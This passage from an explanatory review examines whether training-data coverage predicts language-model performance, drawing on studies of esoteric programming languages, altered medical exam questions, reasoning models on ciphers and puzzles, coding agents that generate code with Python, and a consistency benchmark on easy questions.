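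The number of works on a topic also seems to stop predicting quality for the best models. The rank correlation between the two had a median of 0.55 across the 38 models, but it was 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model's quality averaged 0.85 over all the topics, and the researchers reasonably suggest that this left little room for frequency to make a difference. The topics where it scored 0.90 and 0.43 are therefore an extreme pair, and someone who knew only the counts could not have ranked its other topics by quality.

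An estimate for one task also does not carry over to another in the same field. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched or exceeded senior orthopaedic trainees on a 2024 training exam, yet a third of the references it gave were invented or misrepresented, including some that accompanied correct answers with sound reasoning. A standard fact about bones appears in many books and lecture notes in different words, but the exact title and page numbers of a paper that supports it appear far less often, and only one version is right.

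### Code: the same problems in rare languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems in four levels of difficulty for *EsoLang-Bench*. They asked five models to solve the same problems in each of five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has eight commands that operate on a tape of numbers. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can move across it in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays.

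Every prompt contained documentation for the language. The researchers also tried adding three solved examples, letting the model revise its program up to five times after seeing what the program had done, and using a second model as a critic or planner. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests. None of these setups let the model run programs itself, as coding agents can.

The table sets the number of GitHub repositories on 4 May 2026 beside the best score of any model.

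| Language | Repositories | Best score from documentation alone (%) | Best score with any prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 | 100 |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest level, whatever the prompt. The highest score was 11.2%, from solving 9 of the 20 easy problems in Befunge-98 and none of the other 60.

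Repository counts separate the two mainstream languages from the five esoteric ones, but they don't predict the ranking among the esoteric ones, where the rank correlation between repositories and best scores is only 0.1. One problem is worth 1.25 points, so the order of Unlambda and Shakespeare isn't meaningful. The difference between Befunge-98 and Whitespace is harder to dismiss, because GPT-5.4 solved nine problems in Befunge-98 and none in Whitespace, even though Whitespace has more repositories.

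Sharma and Chopra nevertheless report that the kind of error varies with how scarce the language is. Most of GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were valid but did the wrong thing, while 70% to 100% of its programs in the other three languages failed before they could run. The researchers call those three the scarcest, but by their own count Befunge-98 is scarcer than Whitespace, one of the three. The kind of error seems to depend more on how easy it is to write a valid program in the language.

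Whitespace is an extreme case because a single visible character can make a program invalid in this test. Models kept adding introductions and formatting marks even when the prompt forbade visible characters. Text made up only of blanks is also very improbable, so McCoy and colleagues' argument about improbable outputs predicts that models will struggle with Whitespace regardless of how many Whitespace projects exist. Ordinary data cleaning may add to the difficulty, because removing repeated spaces would destroy Whitespace code.

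The size of the coverage gap depends on how one counts. The final version of *EsoLang-Bench* reports that Python has between 340 and over 60,000 times as many repositories as the esoteric languages. An earlier abstract gave a gap of 1,000 to 100,000 times in training data, and the project page gives 5,000 to 100,000 times. Python has far more coverage under all three estimates, but their lower ends differ by a factor of about 15, which is larger than the difference between several of the rare languages.

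### Are the rare languages just hard?

The esoteric languages are rare, and their inventors also made them awkward on purpose. One of the easy problems is to read two whole numbers and print their sum, which takes one line in Python. Brainfuck has eight commands and reads the numbers one character at a time into cells that hold values up to 255. One of the tests is 999 + 1, so the program has to convert digits into values, carry, and turn the result back into digits. It also has to handle minus signs. A person who knew Brainfuck well would also find this much harder than the Python version.

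Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't push current models' scores into single digits, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and improved on known algorithms. They add that models do well in less common mainstream languages such as Rust, and that performance tends to decline gradually as problems get deeper instead of dropping straight to zero. They also note that all five languages can in principle express any program, and that one of the two researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter.

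The comparison with olympiads is weak because a system that can prove a theorem, like a good mathematician, may still be bad at keeping track of hundreds of tiny steps. Rust is more common than Brainfuck but also less awkward, since it has variables, functions and ordinary arithmetic, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of rarity from that of awkwardness. The author's own solutions are more relevant. They show that the documentation contains enough information to solve the problems, but not how long the work took, and the researchers give no human scores for comparison.

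Sharma and Chopra concede that separating the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty would take an invented language with a controlled amount of training data, and they describe their benchmark as "hard for LLMs by construction". A simpler test is to make an easy language unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues did this by altering Python, and the models did worse than in normal Python but did not collapse. Another study, cited by Sharma and Chopra, used rare languages derived from Python. Worked examples raised accuracy in one of them, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. In Sharma and Chopra's esoteric languages, three worked examples added 0.8 points on average.

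Rarity probably contributes to the failures, and these results suggest that it hurts most when the rare language shares little with common ones. But the drop from 100% to 11% reflects both rarity and awkwardness, so it can't all be attributed to coverage.

### Medical questions without the familiar answer

Medicine is one of the best-covered fields, with 8.5 million works in OpenAlex that mention health. If performance depended only on coverage of a field, models should do well on medical questions however the questions are posed. Researchers have tested this by altering standard exam questions.

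Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, introduced a simple method that replaces the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model that recognises the old answer can't pick it, and has to reject the remaining options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was right, and told six models to reason step by step.

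DeepSeek R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points. With 68 questions, the margins of error are wide (3 to 19 points for DeepSeek R1's loss of 9), but it is fairly clear that the two reasoning models lost less than the rest.

The two versions don't require quite the same reasoning, though Bedi and colleagues argue that they do and that a model that reasons should therefore do equally well on both. A model only has to find the best of four options to answer the original, but to answer the altered version it has to decide that three options are all wrong, and in medicine the second-best treatment is often not clearly wrong. The clinician's check removed about a third of the questions, which suggests how often the change can spoil a question.

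The new option is also difficult in itself. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that people and language models have similar difficulties with such options. Even a model fine-tuned to handle them reached only 57.7% accuracy on these questions, well below its accuracy on ordinary ones.

The original experiment points the same way. Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested 16 models on MMLU, whose 57 subjects include physics and electrical engineering as well as medicine, and on a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Here are five of the models on the English versions, with accuracy in percent:

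| Model | MMLU | MMLU altered | Private exam | Private exam altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the larger loss on MMLU as a sign of contamination. Contamination may explain the larger loss, but it can't explain why models lost half their accuracy on questions they had never seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored far below the 25% or more that it would get by guessing, so it must have avoided the new option. The researchers note that "none of the others" is usually a wrong answer in real exams. If so, the models learned to avoid it from the many exam questions in their training data, much as they learned to look for a trick in every riddle.

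They also claim that models lose more on questions in their original language, which the training data is more likely to contain, but their averages show slightly larger losses in translation. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, while on the Spanish exam it was 49.8% in the original and 50.2% in English. These differences are too small to support either conclusion. The averages also pool all the subjects, so they don't show whether the loss is larger for physics or engineering questions than for others.

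A more natural change is to remove the answer options, since doctors aren't given four possible diagnoses to choose from. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, did this with 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks. The average accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Another language model graded the open-ended answers, and a medical expert who checked a sample of its grades agreed with nearly all of them.

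Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the 31-point drop. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 82.3% then gives a k of about 76%, so guessing accounts for about 6 of the 31 points. Options also help a model legitimately, by letting it rule out wrong answers and by showing how specific the answer should be. Without them, a sensible answer may differ from the official one, and a question that asks which of several statements is true may have no definite answer. Even so, the drop is large enough to show that multiple-choice scores greatly overstate how often these models would produce the official answer without seeing the options.

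Memory of individual questions seems to explain a modest part of the models' accuracy. When models had to reconstruct a question from its answer options alone, the best succeeded about a quarter of the time. All the models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7 points, but most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct.

The two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medical use, had the largest losses, 40 and 38 points. This may be shallow generalisation, in which training on exam-style questions teaches a model to choose between options better than it teaches medicine. On the newest of the three benchmarks, though, the smaller MedGemma lost no more than average. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this explanation using MR-Bench, a test based on real clinical records. Several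 models with extra medical training, including the smaller MedGemma, did better than their base models on exam questions but worse on the records. Even the leading general models scored only about 60% on MR-Bench. For these smaller models, more material about medicine improved one kind of medical task but worsened another, which a single count for the field could not have predicted.

Models' recall of benchmark answers can also vary within a field, as an example from computer security shows. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 challenges in reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Each challenge ends in a secret string. Models could produce some of the strings from one public collection, picoCTF, after reading only the challenge descriptions, but showed almost no such recall for another, NYU-CTF.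 When the researchers renamed or paraphrased challenges that models had solved, the models still solved most of them. A single count for reverse engineering would have given both collections the same score.

### A procedure for estimating coverage

None of these studies combines a count for each field with equally difficult questions from common and rare fields. Someone who needs an estimate can do this on a small scale, such as an engineer who wants to know whether a model will be less reliable on mini-grids (small local electricity networks) than on renewable energy in general.

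1. Decide what the model has to do, and count material that would help with it. For references, count papers. For calculations, count worked examples, because a thousand policy papers on mini-grids may not contain one. OpenAlex has 747 works on mini-grid electrification and 501,950 on renewable energy.

2. Count in at least two ways, record the search terms and the date, and take logarithms. The two topics differ by 2.8 on a base-10 scale. If two sources disagree by a factor of 15, as the estimates for esoteric languages did, that is an uncertainty of 1.2, so the difference here would still be meaningful. A difference of 0.5 would not be.

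3. Look for reasons why the training data might differ from the count. Developers' reports sometimes describe filtering, synthetic data and post-training. For an open-corpus model, search the data itself.

4. Write down a prediction before testing. For references from a model with 70 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues' formula gives 0.54 for renewable energy and 0.24 for mini-grids. No comparable formula exists for calculations, so the prediction can only be that the model will do worse on mini-grids.

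5. Write pairs of questions that differ only in the field. One might ask how many batteries a house with solar panels needs to get through a night, and its partner might ask the same about a village mini-grid, with the same numbers and the same steps. Other pairs should require a fact or rule that specialists in each field would know. People with the relevant training should check that both halves of a pair are equally hard.

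6. Ask each question both with and without the necessary background in the prompt. If the model does worse on the rare questions only when the background is missing, it probably lacks the facts. If it still does worse with the background, it may lack practice with the method, or the rare questions may be harder after all. The models in EsoLang-Bench had full documentation and still failed, which is why their results are so hard to interpret.

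7. Use enough questions. If a model gets 80% of the common questions right and 70% of the rare ones, the standard error of the difference with n of each is √(0.37/n), treating the two sets as independent. It takes about 150 of each to make a gap of 10 points twice the standard error. A test with 20 of each could miss such a gap entirely or produce one by chance.

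## Do longer reasoning and tools remove the gap?

Many of the failures described so far came from models that answered with little or no written reasoning and couldn't run programs. Longer reasoning can make a rare problem easier by splitting it into common steps. Tools can help further, because a program carries out a rare step as reliably as a common one.

### An early test of o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on some of the cipher, acronym and sorting tasks they had earlier given GPT-4. o1 is now several generations old, but the results show what changed when developers began to train models for long reasoning.

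The gap almost disappeared for o1 on five pairs of common and rare tasks. It joined the first letters of words correctly 100% of the time and the second letters 99.9% of the time, whereas GPT-4 scored 76% and 3%. Because scores this close to 100% could hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters more accurately than text with the rarer shift of 12, but only when the correct answer was a fairly improbable sentence.

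The probability of the answer still made a large difference to o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 92% of the sentences in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. The trend was the same for Pig Latin, reversing lists of words, and swapping each article with the word before it.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens. On all four of these tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones, although it scored about the same on both versions. For the other three pairs of common and rare tasks, the token counts hardly differed.

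McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the answer's probability still mattered for o1. First, o1 presumably still writes its working by predicting probable text, and if it considers several lines of working, it may favour the one with the most plausible answer. Second, mistakes are easier to repair in ordinary sentences. If a model decodes each letter correctly 98.5% of the time (an invented figure), it gets all 50 letters of a short sentence right only 47% of the time. The model can correct a wrong letter in an ordinary sentence because it usually produces an obvious misspelling. If the sentence is improbable, the model may miss the error or "correct" a word that was right.

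### How far can post-training reach?

Reasoning models learn to use long chains of reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a right answer. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to strengthen, so this training depends on how often the pretrained model already finds the answer.

Chen and colleagues, who use "coverage" for a property of the model and not of its data, studied this mathematically. They analysed Best-of-N, a method in which a model answers the same question N times and a checker picks the best answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is

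1 − (1 − p)^N

With 100 attempts, this is 63% if p is 1 in 100, but only 0.1% if p is 1 in 100,000.

To extend this to many questions, they define the coverage profile

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a question, y is an answer from a reference source π (such as the training data or an ideal solver), and π̂ is the model. The formula gives the share of reference answers to which the model assigns at most 1/N of the probability that π does, so a low value is good, despite the name.

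Suppose there are 100 questions, each with one right answer that the reference source always gives. The model gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 on 60 of them, 1/50 on 30 and 1/100,000 on the other 10. The ratios in the formula are then 2, 50 and 100,000.

| Attempts per question (N) | Coverage profile | Questions solved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 65 |
| 100 | 10% | 86 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90 |

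Increasing the number of attempts from 10 to 100 makes most of the middle group solvable. A further increase to 1,000 adds little, because the last ten questions would each need about 69,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success.

Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N succeeds with roughly N attempts if and only if the coverage profile is low. Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, which measures how improbable text is under the model on average, but this can be a poor guide to whether Best-of-N will succeed. In the example, raising the model's probability from 1/2 to nearly 1 on the 60 easy questions would improve cross-entropy but hardly change how many questions the model solves in 100 attempts. In an experiment with graph problems, a measure closely related to cross-entropy kept improving throughout training, while the coverage profile sometimes got worse.

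Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and small errors in predicting each token add up over a long text. A simple bound based on the summed error implies that the number of attempts must grow exponentially with length. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile need not depend on length in this way, provided that the model can in principle represent the training distribution. In their experiment, the summed error grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile ended up about the same for all three lengths tested.

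The theory assumes that the training data contains good answers, and gaps in what the model has learned can do more damage when those answers are rare. Suppose that one in ten answers in the data is right, and that the model gives far too little probability to 2% of all the answers. In the worst case, all of that 2% are right answers, so the model gives far too little probability to a fifth of the right ones. If only one answer in a hundred were right, the same 2% could include every right answer.

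The proofs cover only Best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. The last ten questions in the example show why. If training made 16 attempts at each question per round, it would produce a right answer to any given one about once in 6,250 rounds. Reinforcement learning should therefore be good at making an occasional success reliable, but much worse at finding a method that the model almost never tries.

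This limit on post-training isn't fixed, though. Developers can first train the model on worked examples or easier problems, which may raise the probability of solving the hard ones enough for reinforcement learning to work. The model can also solve problems whose answers aren't in its training data, as Bhatia's small model did with new sliding-tile boards. It can even solve some problems fairly often when they are rare in the data.

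### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing with actors and their agents, in which no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

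With long reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks, it typically made its first mistake around move 100. But it failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, making its first mistake around move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rarer on the web, so the models' training data may have included few of them.

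That is a guess, since they didn't count examples of either puzzle, and it fits the three-pair case badly. With a boat for two, that puzzle is the classic problem of three jealous husbands and their wives with different characters, and its 11-crossing solution is widely available. Perhaps the new characters kept the models from using that solution. Or river crossings may be harder for models for reasons other than rarity. The Tower of Hanoi has a short rule that always gives the next move, whereas a river crossing requires checking who is with whom after each trip, and the solution includes a step that seems to undo progress by sending two people back.

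The study's main claim is that accuracy "collapses" to nearly zero once a puzzle is large enough. This happened with every reasoning model and puzzle it tested, and near that point the models began to write shorter reasoning as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping checkers, the models did no better when the prompt included the method. This suggests that a lack of training data about the method was not the main problem. The models may have known the method but made mistakes carrying it out.

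A constant error rate per move can produce a sharp fall in success as the puzzle grows. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks (31 moves), 28% with seven (127 moves) and 8% with eight (255 moves). The same model would complete an 11-move river crossing 90% of the time, so length can't explain the difference between the two puzzles. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results either, because Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

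*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the original paper's results reflect limits on output and flaws in the tests. It adds that a solution's length is a poor measure of difficulty, and that researchers should check that a puzzle has a solution before they mark a model wrong. It concludes that the issue is whether evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing out an answer.

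The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible was correct. Six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version of their paper. This doesn't affect the failures on the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved.

The objection about output limits is right only for the largest puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks takes 4,095 moves, or roughly 41,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move. The prompt also required models to list all the moves of any solution they considered while thinking, and writing the full list twice would exceed the 64,000-token limit. But with eight disks, one list would take only about 2,600 tokens, and the models were already failing. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first mistake with eight disks typically came at around move 40, long before a model could have reached the limit.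 The revised version of their paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether this randomness caused the failures. When they made DeepSeek R1 always choose the most probable token, it solved none of the puzzles with eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine.

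They didn't let the models write programs, on the grounds that programs to solve these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data. That is a reasonable choice for testing whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps by itself. But the results don't show what a model can do when it has a computer, and many people now use these models that way.

### Rare programming languages with an interpreter

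*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same 80 problems in four of the five languages from EsoLang-Bench, where no model had scored above 11.2% without tools. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run commands. The agents could test programs in an interpreter without limit and keep files from one problem to the next. They could submit up to three solutions per problem, and learned only how many of the six hidden tests each one passed. The prompt included a short reference guide to the language but no solved problems.

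The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved. GPT-5.4 ran at a very high reasoning setting.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

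The researchers ran everything three times, and no count varied by more than two problems.

Rarity explains the differences between languages no better with tools than without them. In a public collection of code, Brainfuck files are about ten times as common as Whitespace files and a hundred times as common as Shakespeare files. Yet every agent solved more problems in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, except GPT-5.4, which solved nearly the same number in both.

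In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code, which the researchers call metaprogramming. A Brainfuck program moves a pointer along a row of cells with > and <, and changes the current cell with + and −. To move from the first cell to the sixth and put 48 in it, a programmer types > five times and + 48 times, and then has to remember where the pointer is. A Python program can name each cell, track the pointer and print the right symbols. An agent can also reuse the functions it has written for copying, comparing and adding on later problems.

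Opus 4.6 switched to this approach on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which is to add two whole numbers. Its handwritten program was 1,884 characters long and failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests.

When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. They enforced the ban by removing the agents' command-line access, so part of the drop may come from losing other ways to work on a program. The kind of language used for the generator made little difference. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

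Even without generators, both agents solved far more Brainfuck problems than the five that the best model solved in EsoLang-Bench. The two studies differ in several ways, but much of the difference in results is probably because the agents could test and correct their programs.

Sharma and colleagues report on their project page that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, because the agents could already solve those problems without a generator. That explanation is doubtful for Whitespace, because in one run described in the paper, the agent wrote an 84-line generator before attempting the first problem.

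The weaker agents had the same tools, including an interpreter, but still solved very few problems in Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues tried two ways to help them. One was written advice, based on the strongest agents' work, on how to build a generator and store large numbers digit by digit. The other added a small library of Python functions for doing this, but no solved problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems the agents solved.

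| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini evidently couldn't turn a description of the method into working code, but they could build on code that already worked, so a few files in the workspace made up for most of what they lacked. Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the description or the library. Its score also stayed near the bottom however many times it could run the interpreter, whereas Opus 4.6 improved with more runs.

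These results change which material one should count when estimating coverage. An agent that writes Brainfuck by way of Python relies on what it has learned about Python, programs that translate one language into another, and digit-by-digit arithmetic, all of which are common in training data. Someone who counted only Brainfuck projects would have expected GPT-5.4 to fail, but it succeeded by turning a rare task into a common one.

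The results still don't settle whether the earlier failures happened because the languages are rare or because they are awkward. A generator helps with both problems, since it lets the agent write in a familiar language and handles the bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck tedious for people. The companies may also have given these models practice in such languages.

Scores on familiar material poorly predicted these differences. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2%, but across the four rare languages Kimi K2.5 averaged 11% and GPT-5.4 nearly 100%. Someone choosing an agent for a company's private programming language would learn more from a small test in that language than from SWE-bench Verified.

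### Solving a problem once or every time

AI systems can now prove major theorems, but they still make occasional mistakes on questions that most people find easy. The Google DeepMind benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer such questions. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that change details such as the wording, objects or layout. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

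Many benchmarks report pass@1, the share of single attempts that are right, or pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. The stricter pass^k requires all k attempts to be right, so it can only fall as k grows, while pass@k can only rise. The main score in this exam, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly in each of four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers.

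| Measure | What the model has to do | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Answer a prompt correctly in one attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | Succeed within four attempts | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | Answer all four prompts correctly in all four attempts | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Across the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

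Family pass^4 would be lower than pass@1 even if mistakes fell at random, because a family passes only if all 16 answers are right. A model that was right 97% of the time would then pass only 61% of families. The top models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families. With four attempts at each of the 544 prompts, a 3% error rate gives about 65 mistakes. A family score of 86% means that these all fall in about 19 families, or three or four mistakes per failed family. The models seem to have particular weak spots, where they are right on some attempts and wrong on others.

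The exam measures consistency, not training-data coverage. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and did not estimate how much similar material was in any model's training data. A model might be unreliable on a family because few training examples resemble it, but it could also miss small details in a picture or make random errors on a task that is common in its training data. The 100% on family pass@4 at least shows that the top models can solve these problems, though not every time.

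The scores are also weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four attempts. They also chose questions where a failure would look absurd. An ordinary sample of everyday questions would presumably produce fewer mistakes.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so a prompt with an image was at least about twice as likely to go wrong as one without. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols, probably because reasoning step by step doesn't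 help much if the model has misread the image at the start.

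## Can memorisation be separated from reasoning?

Kelly and colleagues' exam measures how reliably a model answers, but not how it reaches its answers. A model could get a problem right by remembering the answer or by working it out, and it could get a variant wrong by reciting a memorised answer or by making an ordinary slip. Memory and reasoning are harder to separate because a method is itself something a model remembers. A pupil who does long multiplication has memorised the times tables and the procedure, yet most people would say that she works out 47 × 86.

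A test can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. Suppose a model that has only memorised the solution to the jug puzzle gets it right 99% of the time, and a model that uses a method gets it right 90% of the time. (All figures in this paragraph are invented.) A right answer then favours memory by 99 to 90, which is almost no evidence. On a variant that makes the old answer wrong, the first model might be right 2% of the time and the second still 90%. A right answer now favours the method by 45 to 1, and a wrong answer favours memory by nearly 10 to 1.

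If the variant is also harder, so that the method works only half the time, a wrong answer favours memory by only 98 to 50, while a right answer favours the method by 50 to 2. Right answers to variants are therefore usually better evidence than wrong ones.

### Competing definitions

Researchers also use the words "memorisation" and "reasoning" in different ways. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses "reasoning" in a sense close to its everyday meaning, which is reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. This definition describes a process without specifying where the steps come from.

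Other definitions start from behaviour or from the training data. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) says a model has memorised a problem if it solves the problem but fails on a slightly changed version. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, knowledge and reasoning. Memorisation is answering from earlier exposure to the test's own problems. Knowledge is other stored information that helps, such as being able to translate Welsh. Reasoning is applying abstract rules to reach new judgements.

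*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical definition of memorisation close to Wang and colleagues' distributional memorisation. Under this definition, a model memorises to the extent that it favours the tokens that most often occur with the surrounding words in its training data.

A model trained on hundreds of jug puzzles might solve a new one, with jugs of 7 and 4 litres, by the usual sequence of filling, pouring and emptying. By the everyday definition, it reasons if each step follows from the last. By Xie and colleagues' definition, it reasons if it can also solve slightly altered versions. Khouja and colleagues would not call this memorisation, because the model hasn't seen this puzzle, but they might attribute some of its success to knowledge. Li and colleagues' measure could classify many of the steps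 as memorised, because they use the usual words in the usual order. The model does the same thing in each case, so people who disagree about whether it reasons may still agree about what it can do.

### Small changes to knights and knaves

Xie and colleagues turned their definition into a score, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ann are both knights. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight. But then Ben's statement that both are knights would have to be true, which contradicts Ann being a knave. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says that one of them is a knight and the other a knave, the same kind of argument shows that Ann is the knave and Ben the knight.

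Their memorisation score is

M = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where accuracy is the share of puzzles a model solves, and consistency is the share of those that it still solves after a small change. With an accuracy of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.6, the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The model solved 36% of the puzzles only in their original form. A low score shows reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing scores zero.

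A model can get a fairly high memorisation score without having memorised anything. If it solves every puzzle, original or altered, with probability p, its score is p(1 − p), which reaches 0.25 when p is one half. To address this, Xie and colleagues compared puzzles the model had trained on with new ones of the same kind. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a given number of people. Accuracy was generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones, but consistency was lower. Random errors can't explain that combination, since a model that makes fewer of them should be more consistent. On puzzles with eight people, the score on training puzzles was about 0.5, so the models had clearly memorised many answers.

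The models had also learned something more general. Training on puzzles with one number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no working, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. A random guess would succeed once in 256 attempts, because an answer counts only if all eight identities are right. There are around 10²⁴ such puzzles, far too many for the training set to have included the test puzzles by chance.

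Memorising and generalising rose together during training, so a rising score doesn't mean that memory is replacing reasoning. Suppose a model starts with an accuracy of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.4, which gives a score of 0.24, and ends with 0.9 and 0.6, which gives 0.36. The score has gone up even though the model now handles a larger share of its solved puzzles consistently. Llama 3 8B showed this pattern.

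In another experiment, the researchers made every training answer wrong by switching at least one person's identity in each. Llama 3 8B still got better at new puzzles, which it couldn't have done by storing the answers. Most wrong answers would still have had some identities right, and the model may have learned from those. GPT-4o mini didn't improve when trained the same way, so the result may not be general.

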